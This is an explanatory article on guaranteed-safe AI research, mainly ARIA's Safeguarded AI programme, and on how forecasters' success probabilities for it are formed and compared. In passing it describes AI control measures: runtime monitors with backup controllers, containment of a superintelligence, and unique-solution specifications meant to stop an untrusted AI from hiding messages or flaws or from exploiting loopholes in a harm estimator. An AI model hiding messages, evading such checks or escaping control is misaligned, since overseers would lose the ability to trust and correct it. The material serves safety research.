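# Probability-of-success estimates for guaranteed-safe AI and how they are formed

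## What guaranteed-safe AI promises and what would count as success

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research programmes that try to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee is a mathematical argument that the chance of a defined harm stays below a stated number when the system acts in a described environment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and gave it a common definition in their position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They contrast it with current practice, in which developers test a model, ask skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and release it after fixing the faults they find. This testing cannot show that no faults remain. They give the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation before release, yet users got round its precautions within a day.

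The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, has backed one version of the idea since mid-2024 under the name Safeguarded AI. Proponents, sceptics and funders disagree about whether any of it will work. Probabilities are the natural way to state that disagreement, but each one requires a definition of success. "Guaranteed-safe AI succeeds" can mean that engineers have proved something about one piece of software, which they can already do, or that guarantees have made advanced AI much less dangerous. The odds of those two outcomes can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

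### The three components in a small power grid

Every guaranteed-safe AI approach uses three parts. The world model is a formal description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or how improbable they must be. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, given the world model.

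An invented power grid illustrates how they fit together. An island has three 50-megawatt generators, and a controller decides every hour which to run. In the world model, demand can be anything up to 100 megawatts. Each running generator has at most a 1% chance of breaking down in any given hour, independently of the others, and a crew repairs it by the next hour. The specification requires the chance of a blackout on any day to be at most 1%.

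Now the verifier examines a controller that always runs all three generators. The lights go out only if two or more fail in the same hour, and the chance of that is at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Over 24 such hours, the risk adds up to at most 0.72%, so the controller passes. A more economical controller that runs only two generators causes a blackout whenever either of them stops while demand is high. On a day of high demand, the chance of a blackout is about 2% an hour and 38% over the day, so this controller fails.

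The model assigns a probability to breakdowns but not to demand. Maintenance records can supply a breakdown rate, but the odds of a heat wave or a new factory may be unknown, so the proof has to hold for every pattern of demand up to the ceiling. Economists call uncertainty without known odds Knightian, and Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both this and ordinary probabilistic uncertainty. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by proponents to sceptics, uses the term "sound overapproximation" for a model that allows many possibilities, as long as what actually happens is among them. A model that specifies only that demand stays below 100 megawatts is vague but correct, which is enough for the proof.

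The formal definition has the same structure. Let π be the policy (here the controller) and m the world model, which gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier V computes or bounds that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe when V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. In the island example, φ is the daily chance of a blackout, V returns the range from 0 to 0.0072, and any result that stays below 0.01 is permissible.

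Arithmetic of this kind won't work for a national grid, because the controller may be a neural network and the grid can be in far too many states to list. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of ARIA's programme thesis, dated May 2026, Ammann concedes that a direct proof that such a network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes using "neural certificates" instead. These are modelled on the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number, like a height, that falls along every path the system can take. A system with such a function settles back towards its stable point. Finding one by hand is hopeless for a complicated grid, but a network can learn one, and checking it is far easier than finding it. Engineers can therefore leave the search to an untrusted AI and need to trust only the small checking program.

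Because the model may still be wrong, proponents usually add a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions. When the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. The reply to sceptics describes one arrangement in which the verifier needs to prove only that the backup could still rescue the system over the next couple of time steps. This is a much smaller task than proving the advanced controller safe indefinitely.

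### A bound on failure, and how small it has to be

Some sceptics have taken the approach to promise zero failures, which no complex machine in the physical world can achieve. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that guarantees come in several strengths. A yes-or-no proof can establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A sound bound can establish that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. A proof of convergence is weaker still. It shows that the computed estimate would reach the correct bound given unlimited computing time, though at any given moment the estimate may have missed something. All of these fall within the 2024 definition, so the approach does not promise zero failures.

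How small a bound must be depends on the harm. An island might live with a 1% daily chance of a blackout for a while, but a guarantee that leaves a 1% chance of a DNA synthesiser making a pathogen is useless, especially when people are trying to make it do so. Some approaches in the guaranteed-safe AI family do aim to make harm close to impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, list among the near-term benefits synthesisers that provably cannot produce certain pathogens and machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. A forecaster therefore has to ask what bound a given use requires and whether a verifier can establish it for that use.

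### The agendas and their graded levels

The approaches in this family focus on different parts of the problem. Christian Szegedy's agenda focuses on the verifier. He proposes training AI systems to translate the existing literature of mathematics and computer science into formal language, and to prove theorems in it. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover the hardware too, with chips and sensors that demonstrably meet their specifications and reveal tampering. Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, works towards "provably beneficial" machines, which treat human preferences as unknown and must learn them from people. His Berkeley colleague Sanjit Seshia argues for specifying safety at the level of the whole system, since a collision is easy to define but nobody can formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian. The 2024 paper also counts Jeannette Wing's work on trustworthy AI as a central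 example.

Yoshua Bengio's version doesn't require a single agreed world model. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* starts from the fact that many hypotheses can explain the same past data while predicting different futures. Bengio's method searches for a hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence and predicts a high risk from the proposed action. That predicted risk serves as an upper bound on the true risk, and a guardrail blocks the action if the bound is too high. The bound has to be recalculated for every action. So far Bengio and his co-authors have simulated the method only in toy settings small enough to compute the probabilities exactly. He lists many open problems, including how to avoid grossly overestimating harm and how to stop an AI from finding loopholes in the estimator.

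ARIA's programme began with a different design, the "gatekeeper", which Dalrymple (2024) proposed in *Safeguarded AI*, the original version of the thesis. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, other copies would search for proofs, and a training process would turn a powerful model into a network simple enough to verify. Only systems that pass verification would go into use.

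An estimate for the family is therefore not the same as an estimate for Safeguarded AI. The family succeeds if any member does, so it is at least as likely to succeed as its most promising member.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
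| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Judgement of a pool of people | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Natural language, read by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical law | Logic on top, neural networks for human concepts underneath | Automated search for failures from outside |
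| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all under human audit | The same search, using the system's internals |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | As 6, with the search aimed at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | As 7, with a known measure of what remains uncovered |
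| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The island grid is at level 3 for its world model (if experts have audited it), level 3 for its specification and level 10 for its verifier. Level 5 in the first column uses no world model, so it suits properties that do not depend on the surroundings, such as a program never writing outside its own memory, whatever input it receives. A single system can also mix levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

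The position paper sets the standard for a strong guarantee at verifier levels 8 to 10. Dalrymple set ARIA's targets at world-model levels 2 to 4 and verifier levels 7 to 9, after widening the programme to include estimates that are correct only in the limit. A demonstration at verifier level 7 would meet ARIA's original target but miss the paper's standard, so two forecasters who agree on every technical fact could disagree about whether it counts as success.

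### Proof, accuracy and use

The grades describe what a guarantee consists of. A guarantee can still fail in three ways, and people who speak of the "probability of success" often consider only one of them.

Researchers may never find the proof, because many controllers are safe but too complicated for any existing verifier, and even simple properties of ordinary software currently take a lot of specialist labour to prove. Progress here depends mostly on computing and automated reasoning.

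The world model may be wrong. Suppose the island's three generators burn gas from one pipeline, and a fault in the pipeline stops all of them on 2% of days. The proof remains valid because it is about the model, in which the generators fail independently. But the real chance of a blackout is at least 2%, twice what the specification permits. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand and hourly steps, the island's model holds for a day with probability at least 99.76%. Adding the remaining 0.24% to the proven 0.72% risk of a blackout gives 0.96%, just under the 1% limit. Over a year, the guaranteed probability that the model holds throughout falls to 42%.

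The paper gives three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, and the verifier can take that into account, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. The formula above is a very simple case. Second, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This seems right, and it makes errors easier to find, though not less common. Third, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate grasp of the world, so accurate models must be possible wherever the danger is real. But this shows only that a predictive model can exist somewhere, perhaps inside a neural network that nobody can read, while most of the higher grades require a model that people can audit. The paper accepts that accuracy and readability may conflict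 in models of human behaviour. It proposes letting the modelled people do anything within a broad set of behaviours, just as the island's demand may take any value up to the ceiling. If that set is very broad, though, there may be no useful controller that the verifier can approve.

The work could also fail because nobody uses the result. Ammann observes that a proof's value depends on whether people will act on it, and a regulator who did not produce the proof needs some reason to believe that it applies to the system actually running. Dalrymple built the original programme around refuting three claims that correspond fairly closely to these worries: that no one can formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to satisfy such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway.

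Suppose someone thinks the island's proof has an 80% chance of being completed, the model has a 70% chance of being accurate enough if it is, and the operator has a 40% chance of installing the controller if both go well. The chance that the island ends up with a guaranteed controller in operation is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 22%. Asked whether the project will succeed, the same person can truthfully answer "80%" or "22%", depending on whether success means completing the proof or getting the controller into operation. The 0.72% in the proof is a separate figure that bounds the chance of a blackout once everything is in place. A project that aims for a very strong guarantee may still be very unlikely to achieve it.

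### Four levels of success

Proof, accuracy and use can all be achieved for something small or something very large. The following scale, created for this reference, divides achievements by size into four levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

Success level 1 is verified components. AI-assisted methods produce software or hardware components with machine-checked proofs, and people use them. One example would be translating a program from C, an older language prone to security holes, into the safer language Rust, with a proof that the two versions behave alike. Another would be a chip that provably stops working outside a permitted area. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such partial successes to be feasible and useful even if the most ambitious proposals fail. This level needs only a simple world model and a narrow specification, and engineers have done comparable work by hand.

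Success level 2 is guaranteed control in one bounded domain. For example, a learned controller runs part of a real power grid with a proven bound on the probability of failure, and operating experience does not contradict that bound. A result in simulation would not qualify, because it does not test whether the world model is accurate.

At success level 3, guarantees extend over a broad share of AI work. The position paper's more ambitious examples belong here: household robots that help people without hurting them, and a medical adviser whose model covers human physiology. Specifications at this level have to capture concepts like harm, and world models have to include people. No one has defined "broad". A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work permits formal verification, if proponents would limit the most capable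 systems to such tasks. A level 3 forecast needs to specify a fraction like this, such as a tenth or a half, before anyone can score it.

Success level 4 also requires wide adoption early enough to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes society-wide harm. Technical success alone cannot achieve this, because companies and governments would have to choose guaranteed systems over cheaper or more capable ones without guarantees, and do so before the dangerous systems are in general use.

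The step from level 2 to level 3 is probably larger than a successful demonstration would suggest. Dalrymple proposed that the first application areas should have broadly settled science, available measurements, behaviour that is not too sensitive to initial conditions, and an existing controller for comparison. These criteria are sensible for choosing a demonstration, but they also favour the domains where world models are easiest to build. Success in one of those domains is therefore weak evidence about domains that meet none of the criteria.

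### ARIA's goals on the scale

The original thesis spanned levels 2 to 4. Dalrymple wanted a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where an AI system would beat existing operations on performance and robustness, and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The candidate domains were electricity balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. For the applications strand, he asked for an organisation that maintains a real production deployment, which is exactly level 2.

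The larger hope was that such a demonstration would change how the world's AI powers saw their choices. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, they currently expect the guaranteed path to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, so no player wants to wait for it. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and each player would then have good reason to take the guaranteed path if the others did. A scientific consensus would form, and agreement to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, which is level 4, could follow. Dalrymple also wrote that success in any one of the programme's three technical areas would make it valuable, so the thesis contained a modest test of success as well as a very demanding one.

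Version 2.0 set a lower goal on the scale. After ARIA changed course in November 2025, Ammann judged a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper less likely and refocused the programme on societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. Success "in the narrow sense" now means credible proof points before the programme ends in late 2027, along with the open-source toolkit that makes them possible. A verified piece of software would be enough, at level 1, and a certified controller for a physical system would reach level 2. The deeper ambition is for researchers and companies to use the tools in many more domains after the programme ends, which would be a step towards level 3 with no promise of reaching it.

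Between 2024 and 2026, someone could therefore have raised their estimate that Safeguarded AI will succeed and lowered their estimate for level 4 without contradicting themselves.

The new thesis also opens a route that the scale does not capture well. If verified software spread through power stations, hospitals and telephone networks, it might make a society harder for people or rogue AI systems to attack, even if no guarantee ever covered a general-purpose AI. The scale would class this as level 1, however widely the software spread. A forecaster who counts it as level 4 will give a higher estimate than one who does not, and should state that choice.

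### How one person can hold both 90% and 1%

Probabilities for events like these are subjective. They express how strongly a person believes something given their evidence, since no one can rerun the history of AI many times and count the outcomes. They are not arbitrary, though, because they have to be consistent with each other, and once events resolve, someone can check whether those the forecaster gave 70% happened about 70% of the time.

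A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has occurred. The 40% probability for the island's operator was conditional on having a proof and an accurate model.

People commonly estimate a probability of success in two ways. The inside view builds an estimate from the details of the case, usually by judging how likely each necessary step is to succeed. The other approach uses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough for their success rate, or base rate, to inform the estimate. For a programme to make formal proof routine in industry, earlier attempts to do so would be an obvious reference class, but the first difficulty is deciding which attempts were similar enough.

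On a cumulative scale, the chance of reaching each level is the chance of reaching the level below, multiplied by the probability of reaching the higher level given that the lower one has been reached. The figures here are illustrative.

| Success level | Chance if the level below is reached | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verified components | – | 90% |
| 2. Guaranteed control in one domain | 1 in 3 | 30% |
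| 3. Broad share of AI work | 1 in 6 | 5% |
| 4. Wide and early adoption | 1 in 5 | 1% |

Someone who holds these views can say both that guaranteed-safe AI will almost certainly work and that it will almost certainly not make advanced AI safe, even though none of the conditional probabilities is extreme. The estimates are consistent as long as the overall probability never rises from one level to the next down the table. For example, it would be an error to give level 3 a 5% chance and level 4 a 10% chance.

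The table also determines how this person should respond to news. If a guaranteed controller went into service on a real grid tomorrow, level 2 would be certain, and the chance of level 4 would rise from 1% to about 3% (1 in 30). This person would still expect the larger project to fail, even after the demonstration that ARIA originally hoped would produce a global consensus.

Someone can expect guaranteed-safe AI to fail and still want to fund the attempt. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed. Such an investment can be justified by its expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If stopping at level 1 is worth 1 unit, stopping at level 2 is worth 5, stopping at level 3 is worth 50, and reaching level 4 is worth 1,000, then the odds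 in the table give a total of about 14 units, 10 of them from level 4. Raising the chance of level 4 from 1% to 3%, with the other rows unchanged, increases the total to about 33. Most of the expected value therefore depends on the probability of reaching level 4, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

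## The odds that people have stated

Very few people have given a probability that guaranteed-safe AI will work. Proponents tend to write about what is feasible and what deserves funding, while sceptics use words like "skeptical" and "implausible". The percentages that circulate range from about 1% to 96%, but most are not chances of success, and the rest concern different events.

### A supporter's 10–20%

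*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains a plan that Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had outlined the year before and later developed into Safeguarded AI. The plan already had the outline of the gatekeeper design, and building its world model would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and a comment on it contains what seems to be the only probability that a supporter has published.

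The commenter had spent more than 20 hours with Dalrymple over two months and was impressed. They intended to put their own time and resources into the plan "in the hope (10-20%)" that within a couple of years it could become a credible alternative to scaled language models, which companies improve mainly by making them larger.

This is a modest event, because a proposal can become credible before anyone has verified anything, which falls short of even level 1 on the scale of success levels. The figure also seems to be conditional on people making the effort the commenter was about to make. The plan's chance of eventual success could be higher than this figure, because a plan that nobody finds credible in 2025 could still become credible in 2030.

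The forecast's couple of years ended in 2025, and it is hard to say whether it came true because the commenter never named a test. By then ARIA had committed £59 million to the programme, and 17 researchers, including Bengio and Russell, had signed the 2024 position paper. Someone who judges credibility by backing could call that a success, but a company that wanted to replace its language models still had nothing to replace them with. The forecast therefore can't count for or against the commenter's judgement.

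A different commenter gave two much higher figures. They thought Dalrymple was aiming for "infeasible rigor", presumably to reach a system that would make them more than 95% confident of success. They expected that a looser version, with a less precise world model and tests in many simulated worlds, could make them 80% confident. Both figures describe how far someone could trust the finished system, not the chance that anyone finishes it.

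The version more likely to be safe if completed may be less likely to be completed. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance of completing the rigorous version and a 40% chance of completing the looser one. The chance of a complete and safe system is then 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%, for the rigorous version and 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%, for the looser one. A reader who mistook "95%" and "80%" for the odds of success would rank the two versions in the wrong order.

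### Doubts about the same plan

Kolly and Segerie also quote Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI. Soares was "skeptical that davidad's technical hopes will work out", but thought the plan "maybe feasible" if they did. He considered it rare for anyone to have both technical hopes and a plan that might work if those hopes came true, so "maybe feasible" was a compliment, and he was closer to the supporters than "skeptical" alone suggests.

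Another commenter, who gave no numbers, found it "quite implausible" that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory by this method, and thought such a factory was roughly the minimum an AI would have to manage to be useful. They were also unpersuaded by Dalrymple's belief that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

About two years after the post, one of its two authors revisited it and judged that the project had done well at everything except the technical work. Dalrymple had raised money and recruited well-known people, but the small prototypes that were supposed to come first did not exist. The author still thought this was the only plan that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the period of acute danger, but added that it was "probably not going to happen in time". These opinions are compatible, because a plan can be better than its rivals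 and still be unlikely to succeed.

The same goes for a February 2024 post by simeon_c, a LessWrong user affiliated with the organisation SaferAI, who called Dalrymple's programme the most credible alternative to scaled transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Much of the post was about the weaknesses of other approaches to safety, so a reader could agree with all of it and still give the programme a 2% chance of success.

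### Claims that it can be done

Dalrymple also used words rather than a number when he first outlined the plan in 2022. He called two hypotheses it depended on "quite plausible", especially compared with the assumptions behind other long-term safety plans. One was that people and AI systems could build a sufficiently accurate world model that human experts also understand. The other was that some set of features, simple enough for people to understand, would imply safety if a system respected all of them. If "quite plausible" means 70% for each and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 49%.

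Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are more definite in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that building powerful AI to provably satisfy human requirements "will soon be technically feasible" because advanced AI will do the proving. They also argue that no other path guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence. This second claim doesn't imply that the path is likely to succeed, since it would be true even if the chance of success were 1%.

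In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk at the end of that year, Tegmark (2023) asked for proof that harm is impossible under the laws of physics, because a superintelligent adversary would get past anything weaker. A proof that a grid fails on fewer than 1% of days would fall far short of this standard but easily meet the 2024 definition of guaranteed-safe AI, so the odds of meeting one are weak evidence about the odds of meeting the other.

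Two years later, Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the share of test problems solved by automated verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In "vericoding", where an AI model writes code together with a proof that the code is correct, the share solved was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team has begun applying the method to the messaging app Signal. These results are good evidence that success level 1 is within reach. But the test problems came with formal specifications, so the results don't measure how often people can write a correct specification for a hospital or a power station.

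Few other estimates are available. Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Ammann do not appear to have published a probability that guaranteed-safe AI will succeed at any level. Nor do three sceptics whose estimates would be especially useful: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares runs; Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research; and Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture. Leahy's view is available only second-hand, through a remark Dalrymple remembers about the decades the work would take.

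*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an unsigned page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a literal proof that an artificial superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle". The main reason is that proofs are about theories, and theories can be wrong. For example, a circuit diagram may imply that an attacker can't write to a certain memory cell, yet the attacker can corrupt it by rapidly changing the cells on either side, a trick called rowhammer. Dalrymple and his co-authors accept that premise. Their guarantees hold relative to a world model, and they aim to limit a defined harm, which is much less ambitious than proving a mind good. The page's verdict therefore has little bearing on whether they will succeed, although it sounds like the harshest on record.

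### Dalrymple in 2026

Dalrymple announced his departure from ARIA in April 2026, and in July he gave his fullest public assessment so far in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he still thought the approach was technically feasible. He believes that, given enough time, engineers could build a convincing safety case for AI in narrow applications if people can reliably check the specification of what counts as a hazard. He also thinks they could build containers that a superintelligence would not escape for at least 20 or 30 years.

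He thinks the method can work, but he has given up on the other half of the plan, in which every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt it or an equivalent. He says this is no longer feasible, either politically or as a matter of game theory. He also thinks the tools would have had to be ready by now to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. For both reasons, he believes the method will not do what he designed it to do.

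He did offer one new figure, a guess that tasks producing "somewhere around 5 to 12% of GDP" could have specifications with a unique solution. He would want such specifications when using an untrusted superintelligence, because a choice among solutions would let it hide a message or a flaw. For example, many designs for a protective mask could meet a given cost, weight and efficiency. Engineers would therefore add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest surface and then the most uniform curvature, until only one design could be the best. The system would have to deliver that design with a proof that it is the best, or deliver nothing.

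Dalrymple's 5–12% is a share of the economy, not a probability. It still helps in judging success level 3, where "broad" has not been defined. If broad means half of AI work, this method can't reach level 3 even if everything goes right. If it means a tenth, the method may or may not reach it, because Dalrymple's range includes values above and below 10%. GDP is a rough stand-in for AI work, and he offered the figure as a guess, with no calculation.

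Dalrymple puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022. He attributes the fall to the character of recent AI models, which he thinks are becoming wiser, rather than to growing confidence in guarantees. He has shifted his own work toward the character of models.

### A bet on a lock

The clearest odds on record concern a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, one of the projects Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed in *Provably Safe AI* (2024). A commenter whom the others call Zac offered to bet that the project would not be attempted or would fail. He had declined to co-author the 2024 position paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims, but he strongly supported the research as one part of a varied portfolio.

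One of the paper's co-authors took the bet, staking $1,000 against Zac's $10,000. Zac wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof doesn't cover picking, or if nobody has made at least three matching copies. If the lock exists, experts can see the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick it. The co-author wins if the experts make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a serious attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

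Leaving that last outcome aside, a bet at these stakes breaks even when the chance p of a successful lock satisfies

10,000 × p = 1,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. If both are betting purely to make money, Zac thinks the chance is below 9% and his opponent thinks it is above. The bet doesn't reveal how far apart they are. They could hold 8% and 10%, or 1% and 60%. People also make public bets to advertise a disagreement or to encourage the work, and both seemed happy to lose.

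Even this well-defined event mixes whether the lock is possible with whether anyone tries to build it, because Zac wins if the lock proves impossible or if nobody gets round to building it. He had offered to discuss a bet that would count only if someone registered an attempt, which would have isolated the technical question, but the two settled on terms without that condition. Another participant, who defended the projects, declined to bet, explaining that he was saying they should happen, not predicting that they would.

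### A percentage without an author

The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, last edited in January 2026, gives a 1–5% chance that provable safety will be the dominant approach when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This estimate is the only one in circulation for anything close to success level 4, so it matters where it came from.

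The figure is the product of three probabilities: a 15–30% chance that the approach is technically feasible by 2035, a 20–40% chance that verified systems are competitive if it is feasible, and a 40–60% chance that they are adopted if they are competitive. The low ends multiply to 1.2% and the high ends to 7.2%. The page gives a central estimate of 3–5%, which does not match its headline.

Each factor has a line of explanation but no source or named person who believes it. The explanation for the first factor conflicts with the rest of the page. It claims that verification tools need only "3-4 doublings" more, which would make them 8 to 16 times as powerful. Elsewhere, the page puts the gap between the networks those tools can handle and the largest AI models at a factor of a million, or 20 doublings, and projects that the tools will close it between 2039 and 2042. The final range may still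 be a sensible guess, but it doesn't belong among the stated odds because no identifiable person or group has made it.

### The statements side by side

The table lists the statements that can be traced to someone. It includes three unnamed commenters because their remarks have shaped the discussion. Zac's and his opponent's positions share a row.

| Who and when | Event | Success level | Conditions | Number or words |
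|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, 2022 | An accurate, readable world model and an adequate specification are both possible | 3, technical part | None stated | Words: "quite plausible" |
| Supporter, 2023 | The plan becomes a credible alternative to scaled language models | Below 1 | Within a couple of years, with active support | Number: 10–20% |
| Second commenter, 2023 | A finished system is safe | None; trust in the result | Looser world model, many simulated tests | Number: 80%, against over 95% for the strict version |
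| Soares, 2023 | The technical hopes work out | 3, technical part | None stated | Words: "skeptical" |
| Soares, 2023 | The plan can be carried out | 4 | The technical hopes work out | Words: "maybe feasible" |
| Third commenter, 2023 | A robot factory runs with a safety proof | 2 to 3 | By the method in the 2023 post | Words: "quite implausible" |
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | People can build powerful AI that provably meets their requirements | 3 | Advanced AI does the proving | Words: "soon" feasible |
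| simeon_c, 2024 | Ranking against other alternatives | None; a comparison | None stated | Words: "most credible" |
| Zac and a co-author of the 2024 paper, 2024 | A verified lock resists expert picking | 1 | Built by end of 2026, unpicked by end of 2027 | Number: a bet that breaks even at 9% |
| An author of the 2023 post, about 2025 | The plan succeeds in time | 4 | None stated | Words: "probably not" |
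| If Anyone Builds It, about 2025 | A literal proof that a superintelligence will be good | Beyond the scale | None stated | Words: "probably not possible" |
| Dalrymple, July 2026 | Safe use of AI in narrow applications | 2 to 3 | Enough time; specifications that people can check | Words: technically feasible |
| Dalrymple, July 2026 | Tasks with unique solutions | None; a limit on 3 | Enough time to write the specifications | Number: 5–12% of GDP |
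| Dalrymple, July 2026 | All major developers adopt the method | 4 | None stated | Words: not feasible |

### Turning words into numbers

Most of the rows express the odds in words, and research on verbal probabilities gives good reasons not to convert them to numbers. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

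Defining a probability term doesn't ensure that readers will interpret it as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how readers interpret the terms in United Nations climate reports. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but readers typically took it to mean much closer to even odds, even when they had the definitions in front of them.

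Verbal probabilities suggest a conclusion as well as a quantity. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun compared phrases such as "some possibility" and "quite uncertain", which people translate into similar numbers. Participants were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when they read "some possibility". Soares's "skeptical" and a supporter's "hope" may differ in the same way. The one supporter who attached a number to "hope" chose 10–20%, a figure many sceptics would accept.

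Proponents favour the word "feasible", which creates a separate problem because it doesn't express a probability. Something is feasible if people could do it, whether or not they ever will. As of 2026, Dalrymple is fairly certain that the method could work and nearly as certain that the world won't adopt it, so reading his "feasible" as a high chance of success would reverse his view of level 4.

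A careful reader might take Soares's "skeptical" to mean any probability from 5% to 40%. This eightfold range comes from the ambiguity of one word, and disagreement between people could widen it further.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

The stated numbers hardly conflict, because they measure different things. The 96% is a success rate on test problems, the 80% measures trust in a finished system, and the 5–12% is a share of GDP. The remaining figures are a supporter's 10–20% for a credible proposal and the 9% at which a bet about a lock breaks even. One person could accept all of these figures at once. Only in the bet about the lock do two people take opposite sides on the same event, and their estimates may be only a few percentage points apart.

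The verbal judgements overlap more, and on level 4 they now agree. Dalrymple now thinks that universal adoption is unachievable and that the tools will come too late, and the author who returned to the 2023 post also expected the plan to come too late. A participant in the discussion of the lock called it "near certain" that proof requirements would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if they applied to every potentially dangerous use of AI. This objection is close to Dalrymple's own position, since he estimates that his strictest method suits tasks worth 5–12% of GDP, which he describes as far less than unrestricted AI could do.

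The main disagreement is between levels 2 and 3, and factories are the best example. The third commenter in the table found a provably safe factory for making robots quite implausible. Three years later, Dalrymple describes a factory run by a superintelligence in which robots make protective masks, with a proof that they can make nothing else. His example is easier, because the proof only has to cover what comes out of the factory, and a mask can do much less harm than a robot. But the two events are similar enough that if one person would say 5% and the other 80%, they can't both be well calibrated. Neither has given a figure, but if "quite implausible" means 2% to 20%, and "technically feasible", given enough time and effort, means 60% to 90%, their estimates differ by a factor of 3 to 45.

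## Estimates built from the technical steps that must succeed

When estimates for two similar factories may differ by a factor of 45, it helps to know which part of the problem people disagree about. An inside-view estimate can show this, because it judges each necessary step separately. Dalrymple supplied most of the steps in 2022. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he named four hypotheses and thought that his plan would work if all four were true:

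- Scientific sufficiency: people can train a world model that is accurate enough for the task, and human experts can understand it as well as they understand existing science.
- Deontic sufficiency: some set of features, simple enough for people to understand, marks out what must not happen. A system that keeps all of them near zero is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and building such a system is possible.
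- Model-checking feasibility: developers can train systems whose behaviour a verifier can bound. AI may speed up the verifier's search but has no say in whether a proof is correct.
- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train a capable system to do its work within a fixed period without locking in its influence afterwards.

Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the fourth and more tentative about the others. He also expected any failure to show up before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right if the failure is that nobody can find a proof, but it is much less convincing if the world model is wrong, because a wrong model can still yield a valid proof. The island's engineers could not have learned from their proof that all three generators shared a pipeline.

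### The price of a world model

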